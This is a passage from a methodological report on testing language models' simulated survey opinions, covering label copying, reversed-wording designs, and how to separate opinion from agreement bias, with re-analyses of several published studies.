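With error rates of 30%, 20% and 14%, the model copies the label in 18% of its answers, overlooks "not" in 12% and misunderstands the antonym in 2%. Comparing only the first two rows would have attributed all 30% to copying. The researcher should run the same four versions for a person who doesn't believe in ghosts, because a model that answers "true" to everything would show no errors in the table.

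The design needs a good antonym. In Baumgartner's data on extraversion, "talkative" had a loading of 1.17 and "not talkative" 0.75, but "quiet" had only 0.36 and "not quiet" 0.45. Using the opposite word lowered the loading more than negation did, presumably because many sociable people are also quiet at times.

For that reason, people should check every pair before it is used to test a model. Raters should see the original statement with a label and choose the label the same person would give to the reversed one. This is better than asking whether the statements are opposites, since most people would say that "fewer" and "more" are. The labels should include "probably false" as well as "certainly true", because contraries, which can both be false, cause problems mainly when someone rejects the original. Recruiting raters with different views on the subject also helps. Someone who thinks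 gun laws make no difference will notice that a pair leaves out that option sooner than someone who is sure they save lives.

A language model is a poor substitute for these raters. Elkins and Chun tried GPT-4o mini as a judge of the answers, and it agreed with the human coders 81% of the time. The coders used five categories: for, against, uncertain, refusal, and allowed but not required. GPT-4o mini used only three of these, and the newer GPT-5 mini used only "for" and "against". A judge limited to those two can't spot a pair of statements when a reasonable person would reject both.

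## Choosing where the reversed framings go

Once raters have approved a pair of statements, the researcher can reverse the stated opinion, the query or both. Chuang and colleagues reversed only the stated opinion in their balanced check. This detects a model that picks one of the prompt's labels at random, but it can miss a model that matches wording.

### Four designs

The context can contain the stated opinion in its original framing or in both framings, and the query can have its original or its reversed wording. These choices give four designs. The table lists the number of model calls each design needs for one person, one stated opinion and one query. A balanced context (one with both framings) takes two calls because the framings should appear in both orders.

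| Context | Query | What the design controls | Stated sentences | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Nothing; it gives the usual alignment score | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced | Original | Neither label is more frequent in the prompt | 2 | 2 |
| Original | Reversed | Copying the only label no longer gives the expected answer | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced | Reversed | Neither label is more frequent, and a general leaning towards "true" no longer looks like wording-based copying | 2 | 2 |

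Adding a second framing lengthens the prompt only slightly when the prompt states one opinion. Chuang and colleagues' example prompt has about 175 words, and a second framing would add about 18. The added length is a bigger problem for prompts like those in the Swiss study by Haller and colleagues, where 60 earlier answers would become 120. Running all four designs takes six calls instead of one.

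Another drawback of reversed queries is that the survey respondents never answered them, and people don't always give opposite answers to opposite statements. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) counts how often respondents answer two opposite statements on the same side of the midpoint, for example by claiming both a characteristic and its opposite. Humans did so about 8% of the time. A model that imitated these people perfectly would therefore get some reversed queries "wrong", so a contradiction rate near 8% is not evidence against a model.

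### One person and three ways of answering

Suppose a person rates two statements from the belief survey as probably true (+2). One is that no one can converse with the dead, and the other is that no one can have visions that accurately predict future events. The reversed framings are that some people can converse with the dead and that some people can have such visions. The person would rate both of these as probably false (−2).

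The researcher states the opinion about the dead and asks about the visions. A random copier repeats a label from the prompt, choosing at random if there are two. A wording matcher copies the label of the stated sentence worded most like the query. A content reader works out what the person believes and answers accordingly. The table shows each strategy's expected error in scale points.

| Context and query | Random copier | Wording matcher | Content reader |
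|---|---|---|---|
| Original context, original query | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced context, original query | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Original context, reversed query | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Balanced context, reversed query | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With a balanced context, the random copier copies either "probably true" or "probably false". One is right and the other is four points off, so its average error is 2 points for either wording of the query. The wording matcher is right for both wordings. It pairs "No one is capable" with "No one is able" and copies "probably true". If the query is also reversed, it pairs "Some people are capable" with "Some people are able" and copies "probably false".

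The wording matcher fails only when the context is original and the query is reversed, because the only label in the prompt is then "probably true" and the right answer is "probably false". A test therefore needs this combination to distinguish a wording matcher from a content reader, and balancing the context alone isn't enough.

This weakens the balanced check on the Ghost statements in particular. Many of them begin with "No one", "Nobody" or "It is not possible". The original framing of the stated opinion is also a denial, so a wording matcher would usually choose it over the reversed framing and get the same label as before. Some of the improvement that remained after balancing could have come from this copying.

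A model can also make errors on a reversed query without copying labels. One that answers "probably true" to everything would also be four points off for this person. The balanced context with a reversed query helps distinguish the two, because the wording matcher's error drops to 0 while the constant answerer's stays at 4. Including people who believe in the supernatural also helps, because a constant answerer makes its errors about them on the original query instead.

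Real opinions are less neatly related than in this example. Suppose that 65% of people give +2 to both statements or −2 to both, and the rest give +2 to one and −2 to the other. With an original context, a copier's average error is 1.4 points on the original query and 2.6 on the reversed one. A model that interprets the stated opinion correctly and always predicts that the second opinion will match it has an average error of 1.4 on both. Even a model that interprets every sentence correctly will make mistakes about people with unusual combinations of views, so the researcher should look at how the error changes between designs.

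### Evidence that models match wording

The comparison above is based only on the design and doesn't show that any real model is a wording matcher. No one seems to have run all four designs on opinions. Earlier work on labeled examples found that models tend to copy the label of the most similar example, and two other experiments test parts of the argument.

Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, point out that a model could predict opinions well just by repeating the answer to the most similar statement in its prompt. They gave GPT-4o an answer to one statement and asked it to predict the answer to another. They did this with each of five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for every pairing of 64 statements, which took 20,160 prompts. They then calculated the correlation between the stated and predicted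 answers for each pair.

A model that always repeated the label would produce a correlation of +1 for every pair. GPT-4o's correlations clustered near −1 as well as near +1, so for many pairs it reversed the label. These pairs work much like an original context with a reversed query, because the expected answer has the opposite label. GPT-4o also matched the human pattern fairly well. Its correlations correlated at 0.77 with those among 376 American respondents, and at 0.72 when Ma and Powell kept only pairs with little similarity in meaning. But it exaggerated the links, since the human correlations ranged only from −0.65 to 0.76.

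This is good evidence that GPT-4o was not simply copying. It doesn't show what the model would do with a balanced context, because each prompt contained only one stated opinion and the model never had to choose between two labels.

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made models choose between copying an example and applying definitions, though with invented words instead of opinions. One prompt defines the word endings "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many, and gives examples such as "zud-or-um" for one big zud. The model must then name many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

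Of the 17 models tested, six strongly preferred the copied answer, putting at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability on it. Eight put at most 30% on it, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. When Yang and colleagues removed the closest example from the prompt, the copied answer became less likely. Removing unrelated lines had little effect.

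Copying from the closest example is therefore common enough that an opinion test should include a check for it. The result can't be used to estimate how often models copy when the test is about opinions, because their training data contains far more about ghosts and gun laws than about wugs, and because the experiment did not include the largest commercial models.

The same idea can make a balanced context more informative if the researcher chooses a query that resembles one framing in wording but has the same keying as the other. For example, the sceptic above would probably accept "Some people who claim to see the future are only guessing". It is worded more like "Some people are able to converse with the dead", which the prompt labels "probably false", so a wording matcher would copy that label and be wrong. Because the query is not a reversal of any statement, a few like it would test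 for wording-based copying without requiring the model to understand a reversed query.

### Both orders of the two framings

A balanced context contains equal numbers of both labels, but one of them still comes last. If a model is biased toward the last label, as GPT-3 is, its answer will depend on which framing comes second.

Random ordering, which Chuang and colleagues used, evens out this preference on average, but using a single random order per prompt adds noise. Suppose a model copies the last label in 20% of its answers and answers from the content in the rest. For the sceptic above, its average error on the original query is 0 when the original framing comes last and 0.8 when the reversed framing does. In a test with 100 prompts, the reversed framing will usually come last in 40 to 60 of them, so the expected error will usually be between 0.32 and 0.48, depending only on the random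 orders drawn.

That range is wider than the 0.07 points that ChatGPT lost through balancing. This matters little in the belief-network experiment, which had 31,020 prompts per condition (564 people times 55 queries). If the researchers drew a new order for each prompt, the two orders would have been almost equally common. In a small test, or in the results for one statement, the noise can hide a real difference or create a false one.

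Running every prompt in both orders removes this source of noise and measures the preference. In the example, the average is 0.4 no matter how the people differ, and the gap of 0.8 between the two orders shows that the model responds to the last label. If the budget allows only one call per prompt, the researcher can assign each order to exactly half of the prompts. This prevents an uneven split, but the two orders are then tested on different people, so the estimate of the preference is less precise.

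The copy rate for the last label, meaning how often the answer matches it, gives a quick summary. It is best to count only whether the answer and the label are on the same side, "true" or "false". A model that answers only from the content gives the same answer in both orders, so it matches the last label exactly half of the time. The model in the example would match it in 60% of its answers, because it copies the label in 20% and would match it in half of the other 80%.

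A long list of stated opinions has too many possible orders to run them all. A practical alternative is to shuffle the list once, then run it forwards and backwards, so that each framing comes before its partner in one run and after it in the other. If the list begins and ends with opposite labels, the last label before the query also differs between the two runs.

### Replacing a wording and pairing two wordings

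Some studies reverse a question and ask only the new version. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried this to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that other people would approve of. They created 5,441 simulated respondents from the demographics of the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. The prompts gave each respondent's ideology and party but none of their answers to other survey questions, so the study did not test label copying.

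The team could reverse six of their ten questions. They measured the desirability gap, which is how much further the simulated answers leaned towards the socially approved option than the human answers did. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no difference. The table shows how the average size of the gap changed when the reversed questions replaced the originals. A negative number means the gap shrank, which is an improvement. The last column is a new calculation from the published results for each question.

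| Model | All six questions | Without the question on gender roles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.012 | −0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.157 | +0.023 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.114 | −0.042 |

On average, the reversed questions made all three models worse, but the uncertainty intervals were wide and included zero. One question had a very large effect. The original asks whether it is better or worse for a family, or makes no difference, if the man works and the woman takes care of the home. The reversed version asks the same about both partners sharing the work and the care of the home. A person can approve of both arrangements. Only about 5% of the human respondents called the traditional arrangement worse, while almost all of GPT-4.1-mini's simulated respondents called sharing better, and the scoring treated these two answers as equivalent. Chapala and colleagues suspect that the new wording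 changed what the question measured.

Other reversals had similar problems. The question on same-sex couples offered marriage, civil unions or no legal recognition, and the reversed version asked which option the respondent disagreed with most. Someone who prefers civil unions has to name one of the other two, so the reversed scoring puts that person at an extreme.

The question on refugees had a much cleaner reversal, from allowing them into the country to prohibiting them from coming. Even so, the gap shrank by 0.220 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.085 for GPT-4.1-mini but grew by 0.182 for Llama-3.1-70B. "Favor" was the first answer option in both versions, so a model that tends to choose that word or the first option would overstate support for refugees in the original and understate it in the reversal. Replacing one version with the other therefore reverses this error without removing it, and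 whether the model's answers move closer to the human ones depends on its other errors.

Asking each simulated respondent both versions would have shown how much of each answer depended on the wording. The existing runs can't be paired afterwards, because each one drew a new set of respondents. The mixed results are a reason to doubt that reversed questions can replace the originals, especially when the reversal changes the topic, but they aren't evidence against pairing. Pairing uses the reversed version to measure the effect of wording, so it doesn't require assuming that one version is less biased.

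### A minimum design

A small team could run a useful test with ten pairs of topics from an existing survey, each pair with one stated opinion and one query. For each pair, the team needs 50 people who accept the stated opinion and 50 who reject it, along with their answers to the query. Before the test, raters should approve the reversals of both statements, and the model should pass a comprehension test on the same wordings.

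The queries should not all follow the same template as the stated opinions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) predicted how accurate a model would be on new survey questions. Its 68 questions covered 14 types of task, and the study kept all questions of the same type together in either training or testing, because they were so similar that splitting them would have made the predictions look too accurate. An opinion test can likewise take the query from a different block of the questionnaire, as long as the human answers show that the two opinions are related. Two or three of the ten queries should resemble the framing with the opposite keying, as the query about guessing the future does.

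For every person and topic pair, the team runs the four designs, with both orders for the balanced contexts, which takes six calls. Two more calls, with demographics but no stated opinion, measure how well the model does on the original and reversed queries without a label to copy. The total is 8,000 calls per model, about a quarter of what Chuang and colleagues needed for a single condition. All of their experiments with ChatGPT and GPT-4o mini cost about $400, so the expense should be manageable with a similarly priced model.

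If 8,000 calls are too many, the team can save 2,000 by leaving out the balanced context with the original query. The balanced context with the reversed query also detects a random copier, and it distinguishes a wording matcher from a model that always answers "true". However, leaving out the original query makes the results harder to compare with the published balanced check.

The team should report the error separately for each design, broken down by order and by people's side of the issue. An average over all four designs would hide the failure of a wording matcher, because it fails in only one of them. To estimate the uncertainty, the team should resample people rather than individual answers, because the answers simulated for one person are not independent.

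An error that rises only with the original context and reversed query suggests wording-based copying. If it also rises with both balanced contexts, the model is probably choosing between labels without regard to wording, and the difference between the two orders shows whether it favours the last label. An error that rises for reversed queries in every context, including the prompts with no stated opinion, suggests that the model is misreading the query or leaning towards one answer. Misreading the query raises the error for people on both sides of the issue, while leaning towards "true" raises it for one side and lowers it for the other.

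## Computing opinion and response bias from paired answers

The paired answers that expose copying also show how strongly a model tends to answer "true" or "agree". If a person or model rates both a statement and its reversal, simple arithmetic separates the two ratings into an opinion and a response bias.

### Response sets in human tests

The idea comes from research on how people answer tests. In the 1940s the psychologist Lee Cronbach studied what he called response sets, habits that lead people to answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. Samuel Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* gives the example of true-false exams. Students who don't know an answer tend to choose "true", so they gain marks when "true" is correct and lose them when it isn't. A teacher can detect the habit by scoring the two kinds of item separately.

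By 1950 Cronbach was recommending that testers change the form of the test, write clearer instructions, or calculate a separate score for the response set and use it to correct the main one. Balanced keying makes such a score possible because half of the items count "agree" towards the trait and half count it against. A habit of agreeing raises agreement with both halves, while the trait raises agreement with one half and lowers it with the other. In 1960 Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston studied the habit itself, describing "yeasayers" and "naysayers", and found that people who tended to agree were also more extroverted, expressive and impulsive.

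The bias toward agreeing may involve more than one tendency. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, distinguished a tendency to agree with items one can't answer from a tendency to accept many different descriptions of oneself. Someone with the second tendency might accept both "talkative" and "quiet" but reject "not talkative", so the measured bias can depend on how the reversals are worded.

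### Splitting a pair of answers

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the reasoning behind balanced keying as an equation. They treat each language model as one respondent, whose answer to an item is:

answer = midpoint + keying × (opinion − midpoint) + bias + noise

Keying is +1 for an original statement and −1 for a reversed one. The opinion (the "trait" in the paper, which deals with personality and risk-taking) is a position on the answer scale. The bias is positive for respondents who lean towards agreeing and negative for those who lean towards disagreeing. Over enough items the noise averages out, which leaves:

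original mean = opinion + bias

reversed mean = 2 × midpoint − opinion + bias

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the opinion:

opinion = midpoint + (original mean − reversed mean) / 2

bias = (original mean + reversed mean) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose a model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5 average 4.2 for the original statements and 3.6 for the reversed ones. Half the difference is 0.3, so the opinion is 3.3, barely above the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 3.9, which is 0.9 above the midpoint, so the bias is +0.9. A researcher who used only the original statements would have reported an opinion of 4.2.

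Many studies first recode the reversed answers, so that 3.6 becomes 6 − 3.6 = 2.4. This swaps the roles of the average and the difference. The average of 4.2 and 2.4 now gives the opinion, 3.3, and half their difference gives the bias, 0.9.

The original and reversed means should have equal weight even if the questionnaire has more items of one kind. The Lithuanian scale on attitudes to change has 13 items keyed one way and 5 keyed the other. If a researcher recodes the answers and averages all 18, a bias of 0.9 shifts the result by 0.9 × (13 − 5) / 18, or 0.4 points. Averaging each kind separately, then averaging the two means, removes this shift.

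The equation assumes that the bias adds the same amount to every answer, which is impossible near the ends of the scale. For a respondent with an opinion of 4.8 and a bias of +0.9, the equation predicts an answer of 5.7 to the original statement, but the scale ends at 5, so the recorded answer is 5. The reversed answer is 2.1, so the formulas give an opinion of 4.45 and a bias of 0.55, both too small.

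An opinion-alignment test also needs to correct the human answers in the same way. If people rated only the original statements, their answers still contain response bias. Correcting only the model's answers would then make a model that imitated people perfectly, including their bias, appear to differ from them.

With many respondents, the same equations show how much of the variation between them comes from bias. If respondents differ mainly in their opinions, those with high original means have low reversed means, and the correlation ρ between the two is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, the two means rise together. As long as opinion and bias are unrelated and there are enough items to average out the noise:

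share of variation due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −0.6 gives a share of 20%, and +0.6 gives 80%. Meyer and colleagues used this formula to argue that models' apparent personality differences are mostly response bias.

### Yes-or-no answers

With two labels, the rates of agreement take the place of the means. If p is the rate of agreement with a statement and q the rate of agreement with its contradictory, a coherent respondent's rates add up to 1, because every "yes" to one is a "no" to the other. Any departure from 1 is response bias:

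opinion = (p + 1 − q) / 2

bias = (p + q − 1) / 2

A model that agrees with a statement 70% of the time and with its contradictory 50% of the time has an opinion of 60% and a bias of +10 percentage points.

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, used this version with eight models, six languages and up to 105 short moral stories. They asked, for example, whether what a character did was wrong, and separately whether it was right. The average bias was −0.11, meaning that the two rates of "yes" added up to only about 0.78. It was negative in all 48 combinations of model and language. (Some of this may be reasonable, since an act can be neither right nor wrong.)

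Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that five models leaned towards "no" when answering questions about legal texts in English. When he replaced a choice between two named options with a yes-or-no question, all five chose the "no" option more often. Four of them also said "no" more often when the question was "Do you disagree...?", where "no" means agreement. These four therefore preferred the word "no", whichever answer it stood for. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

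The calculation works only if the researcher knows what a "yes" means. Huang and colleagues also asked negative questions, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", and scored each reply twice, once by its opening word and once by another model's judgment of the whole sentence. On average, the two scores disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The models mostly kept their judgments when the questions were negative but used "yes" differently, and the bias calculated from the opening word changed sign in 19 of the 48 combinations.

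The same arithmetic can correct a model's measured threshold for saying "yes". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Most models needed stronger evidence than they should have before saying "yes", which looks like caution. The researchers then asked whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" now favoured using it. In 4 of the 16 models tested both ways, a preference for the word "no" accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 remained cautious after the correction.

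### A test of geopolitical opinions

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied balanced keying to political questions about the United States and China, using a pair of opposing statements on each of seven topics. In one pair, the first statement was that a formal US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the second was that it would do more to undermine stability than to preserve it. Each of the 11 models answered every statement 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,712 responses.

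The models could choose from "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", which Guey and colleagues scored from +2 to −2. They scored an answer 0 if the model refused to take a side. They then changed signs where necessary so that positive scores favoured the United States and negative ones China. A model's net lean is the average of its scores on the two framings, and its "swing" is half the difference between them, ignoring the sign. Guey and colleagues treat the swing as the size of the model's tendency to agree.

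All five Chinese models leaned towards China, averaging −0.75. The five American models averaged +0.12, with scores on both sides of zero. Every model's answers favoured China more in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. A general tendency to agree more in Mandarin can't explain this, because it cancels out within each pair.

The paper supports its method mainly by comparing Mistral Small, a French model, with Qwen3.6 Plus, a Chinese one. Both have a swing of 0.22, but Mistral's net lean is +0.045 and Qwen's is −0.73. Guey and colleagues conclude that the two models have the same agreement bias and that only Qwen has a real position. However, Mistral's average answer before sign changes, which the paper calls raw agreement, is +1.22, more than five times its swing.

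### Why Mistral's swing is so small

The swing is small because most of Mistral's agreement cancels out between topics. On four topics (Taiwan, tariffs, Xinjiang and semiconductors), agreeing with the first framing counts as pro-American. On the other three (the South China Sea, the Belt and Road Initiative and alternatives to the dollar), it counts as pro-Chinese. A model that agrees with everything to the same degree a therefore gets these averages:

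first framing = (4a − 3a) / 7 = a / 7

reversed framing = (−4a + 3a) / 7 = −a / 7

Half the difference is a/7, so the swing includes only a seventh of the model's tendency to agree. With eight topics, four keyed each way, that share would be zero. The table compares this prediction with the published figures for five of the models.

| Model | Net lean | Raw agreement | Swing if agreement were uniform | Published swing |
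|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | +0.045 | +1.216 | 0.174 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.523 | +0.885 | 0.126 | 0.079 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.194 | +0.277 | 0.040 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | −0.727 | −0.535 | 0.076 | 0.224 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.285 | −0.692 | 0.099 | 0.268 |

If Mistral agreed uniformly, its swing would be 0.174, so the cancellation explains why a raw agreement of 1.22 shrinks to about 0.2. The remaining difference reflects how much the model's agreement varies between the two groups of topics. This variation accounts for most of the swing in DeepSeek and Qwen. DeepSeek's swing is therefore three times GPT-4o mini's, although GPT-4o mini agrees far more.

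Equal swings therefore don't mean equal agreement bias. The published figures leave out the direction of the swing, but they imply that Mistral tends to agree, with average agreement of at least 0.87 on both groups of topics, while Qwen tends to disagree, with an average of −0.27 or lower on both. Raw agreement, which the paper reports only for comparison, is the better measure of response bias here. Because the midpoint of the scale is 0, the average of the unsigned answers to both framings equals the bias in Meyer and colleagues' formula.

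The net leans are not affected, because the tendency to agree cancels out within each pair of framings before the topics are averaged. Qwen still leans towards China, although the two models are not the matched pair that the paper describes.

### What counts as one observation

Each model in the study gave 1,792 answers, but these provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence about its opinions. The 64 repeats of a question differ only in the randomly chosen phrases around it and in small variations in the model's output. They show how stable the answer to that question is, but 64 answers about Taiwan, for example, don't help predict the answer about tariffs.

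Guey and colleagues call each combination of model, topic, language and framing a cell, and there are 28 cells per model. The uncertainty of a model's average score depends on both the cells and the repeats:

variance of the average = variance between cells / number of cells + variance within cells / number of answers

Across the whole study, the variance between cells was about 1.51 and the variance within them was 0.48. If these values roughly hold for a single model, one call per cell would give a standard error of 0.27 points. The 64 calls per cell reduce it to 0.23, and even a million would leave it there. Treating all 1,792 answers as independent would give 0.03, which is too small by a factor of about seven.

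Guey and colleagues avoid this mistake by testing each model's lean on its 28 cell averages. It would be slightly better to average the two framings of each question first, leaving 14 values. When a model disagrees with both framings, one cell comes out pro-American and the other pro-Chinese, which adds scatter unrelated to its opinion. For Gemini, which tends to disagree, averaging the pairs lowers the p-value from 0.12 to 0.04. The researchers treat Gemini's lean as unproven with either p-value, partly because they tested 11 models and some small p-values are likely by chance.

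Two translations of one question aren't fully independent either, so a stricter test treats each of the seven topics as one observation. The 95% intervals calculated from the published topic scores are about −1.3 to −0.1 for Qwen's lean and about −0.3 to +0.3 for Mistral's. Qwen's interval still excludes zero, but the size of its lean is very uncertain. Only more topics would narrow these intervals much.

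For claims about groups of models, the unit of analysis is the model. The comparison between Chinese and American models therefore rests on five of each, however many times each one answered. Two of the five American models come from OpenAI, so even these five may not be fully independent. Huang and colleagues similarly average the repeated replies to each question before combining questions, so that asking a question more often doesn't give it more weight.

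### What a score of zero can mean

An opinion score at the midpoint can come from very different answers. The table shows four respondents on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Respondent | Original mean | Reversed mean | Opinion | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "neutral" to both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Strongly agrees with both | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Strongly disagrees with both | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Picks 1 or 5 at random each time | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

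All four respondents have the same opinion score. Reporting the bias as well identifies the two who contradict themselves, but distinguishing the neutral respondent from the random one also requires the spread of their answers.

Guey and colleagues call Mistral "genuinely neutral", but the model did not give neutral answers. The share of its responses that took no side was 0.0% on every topic. Its net lean is close to zero largely because it agreed with statements and their reversals. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite comes closer to real neutrality on the South China Sea, where its average was −0.16 and 79% of its answers took no side. (Declining to answer a sensitive question is still not the same as having a balanced view.)

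Averaging over topics can also hide strong opinions. Grok 4.3 scored +1.36 on Taiwan and on semiconductors and −1.32 on alternatives to the dollar, but overall it looks neutral on both measures, with a net lean of −0.07 and almost no agreement bias. Researchers should therefore report both estimates for each topic before averaging them.

Misread reversals can also produce a neutral opinion score. If a model holds an opinion of 4.5 but overlooks the "not" in the reversed statement, it answers 4.5 to both. The formulas then give an opinion of 3 and a bias of +1.5, although the model has a clear opinion and no general tendency to agree.

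Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found signs of this in their survey of Lithuanian employees. They calculated the same half-sum for the models and measured its difference from the employees' half-sum in human standard deviations. Solar Decide Flash scored 3.5 above the employees and Microsoft-Decision-1 scored 2.7 above, which makes both appear to be extreme yeasayers, but only Solar Decide Flash agreed more than the employees did with both kinds of item, by 3.4 and 3.7 standard deviations. Microsoft-Decision-1 was 0.9 below them on the original items and 6.2 above them on the reversed ones. On the reversed item "I usually resist new ideas", it averaged 3.86 out of 5, while the employees averaged 1.86.

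## How much of models' measured opinion is response bias

The largest study so far suggests that response bias is common among language models, at least on personality tests, and not just a fault of a few unusual ones like Solar Decide Flash. Meyer and colleagues treated 56 models as individual respondents and found that most of the differences between them came from response bias. Other researchers have also found such biases but disagree about whether models lean towards "yes" or "no".

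### Differences between 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave each model a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They presented each item in a new chat so that a model could not copy its earlier answers. For each trait, 40% to 60% of the items are reversed. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an original item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one.

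People who agree more with the original items usually agree less with the reversed ones, but the models that agreed more with the original items also agreed more with the reversed ones. The table shows the correlation between each respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | Without five models that never varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
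| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

With the estimators for paired answers, response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Excluding the five models that each gave the same number for all 300 items lowers the models' share only to about 78% to 87%.

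Misread negations don't explain the result. When Meyer and colleagues used only the reversed items that contain no negation, the correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08. Sycophancy doesn't explain it well either, because it should make models agree too much, but some leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing.

### What the 81–90% refers to

These percentages describe differences between models, not the share of any one model's answer that comes from bias. Suppose three models hold opinions of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, with biases of +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Bias accounts for 90% of the variation between them, even though all three clearly agree with the statement. When models hold similar views, even small biases can account for most of the difference between them.

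The models in the personality study did not share a strong profile of this kind. After the correction for bias, most were close to the midpoint on every trait, so their uncorrected profiles depended heavily on which items the researcher used.

Models differ in more than their response bias. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or how moral a word is. On average, 16.9% of the variation came from particular models rating particular words unusually high or low, which a general tendency to give high ratings can't explain. This share ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. Bias was especially large for morality, where some models rated words in general as more moral than other models did.

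The 16.9% may still include another response habit, favouring the ends of the scale. The statistical model accounts for each language model rating all words higher or lower by a fixed amount, but not for this habit. A language model that exaggerates every judgment would therefore appear to have individual views about particular words.

### Why one-sided questionnaires look reliable

Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by whether its items correlate with each other. Once the reversed items are recoded, someone who scores high on one item should score high on the others. A common measure of this consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which increases with the average correlation between items and is close to 1 for a very consistent questionnaire.

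Meyer and colleagues looked at this kind of consistency in 29 instruments: the five personality traits and 24 measures of risk-taking, for which they had answers from 1,507 people. Some risk measures are questionnaires, and others ask for choices between gambles. A gamble counts as reversed if the risky option is A instead of B, so a preference for one letter affects the score in the same way as a preference for "agree" on a questionnaire.

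The larger the share of reversed items in an instrument, the less consistent the models' answers appeared, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as good evidence of a real trait. On instruments with about half their items reversed, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and alpha was sometimes negative.

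Response bias alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a group of models differ only in how readily they agree. Two items with the same keying then have a correlation of +1 across the models. An original item and a recoded reversed item have a correlation of −1, because agreeing raises one score and lowers the other. The average over all pairs is:

average correlation = 2 × share of same-keyed pairs − 1

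For ten items, this gives 1 if none is reversed, 0.60 if one is, 0.07 if three are and −0.11 if five are. None of the statements in the belief survey used by Chuang and colleagues is reversed relative to the others, so this group of models would look perfectly consistent on it without holding any beliefs about topics such as ghosts or gun laws.

The −0.95 correlation remained strong when Meyer and colleagues changed the prompts, staying between −0.83 and −0.95 in ten conditions. These included showing the model its earlier answers and listing the answer options in the opposite order. Reversing the scale for every item doesn't separate bias from trait, because all the items still point the same way. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it for only half of the items, which can be done without rewording any statements, but no one has tested this yet.

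### From personality to opinions

Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk preference and leave open whether their results extend to other subjects. There is reason to expect a similar bias in opinion tests, many of which use the same agree–disagree scales. The bias was also larger on the risk instruments than on the personality tests (0.51 against 0.30 on average), so personality tests don't seem to be especially prone to it. Meyer and colleagues suspect that models have seen more personality tests than risk questionnaires in training.

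However, some personality items make little sense for a language model. A model that disagrees both with liking parties and with avoiding them may do so because neither applies to it, but the formula counts this as a bias towards disagreeing. Statements about gun laws or taxes don't require the respondent to have a body or a social life. Models also differ in their political positions, which increases the share of variation due to opinion.

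We can make a rough comparison using five models from Guey and colleagues' study of US–China opinions, whose published leans and agreement scores were discussed earlier (Mistral Small, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). The variance is 0.44 for the net lean and 0.71 for raw agreement, so bias accounts for about 62% of the variation between the models. This is less than on the personality traits, but five models picked from a group of 11 are too few for a reliable estimate.

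The personality result is even less informative about tests in which one model imitates many people. If a model adds the same bias to every answer, the correlation between the simulated and real people's answers is unaffected, but the mean absolute error can change a lot. A model with a bias of +1 that otherwise predicts everyone perfectly would have a correlation of 1 and an error of one point. Bias can create false differences between simulated people only if it varies with the person described in the prompt. Label copying varies in this way because the label in the prompt changes from person to person.

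### Why studies disagree about the direction

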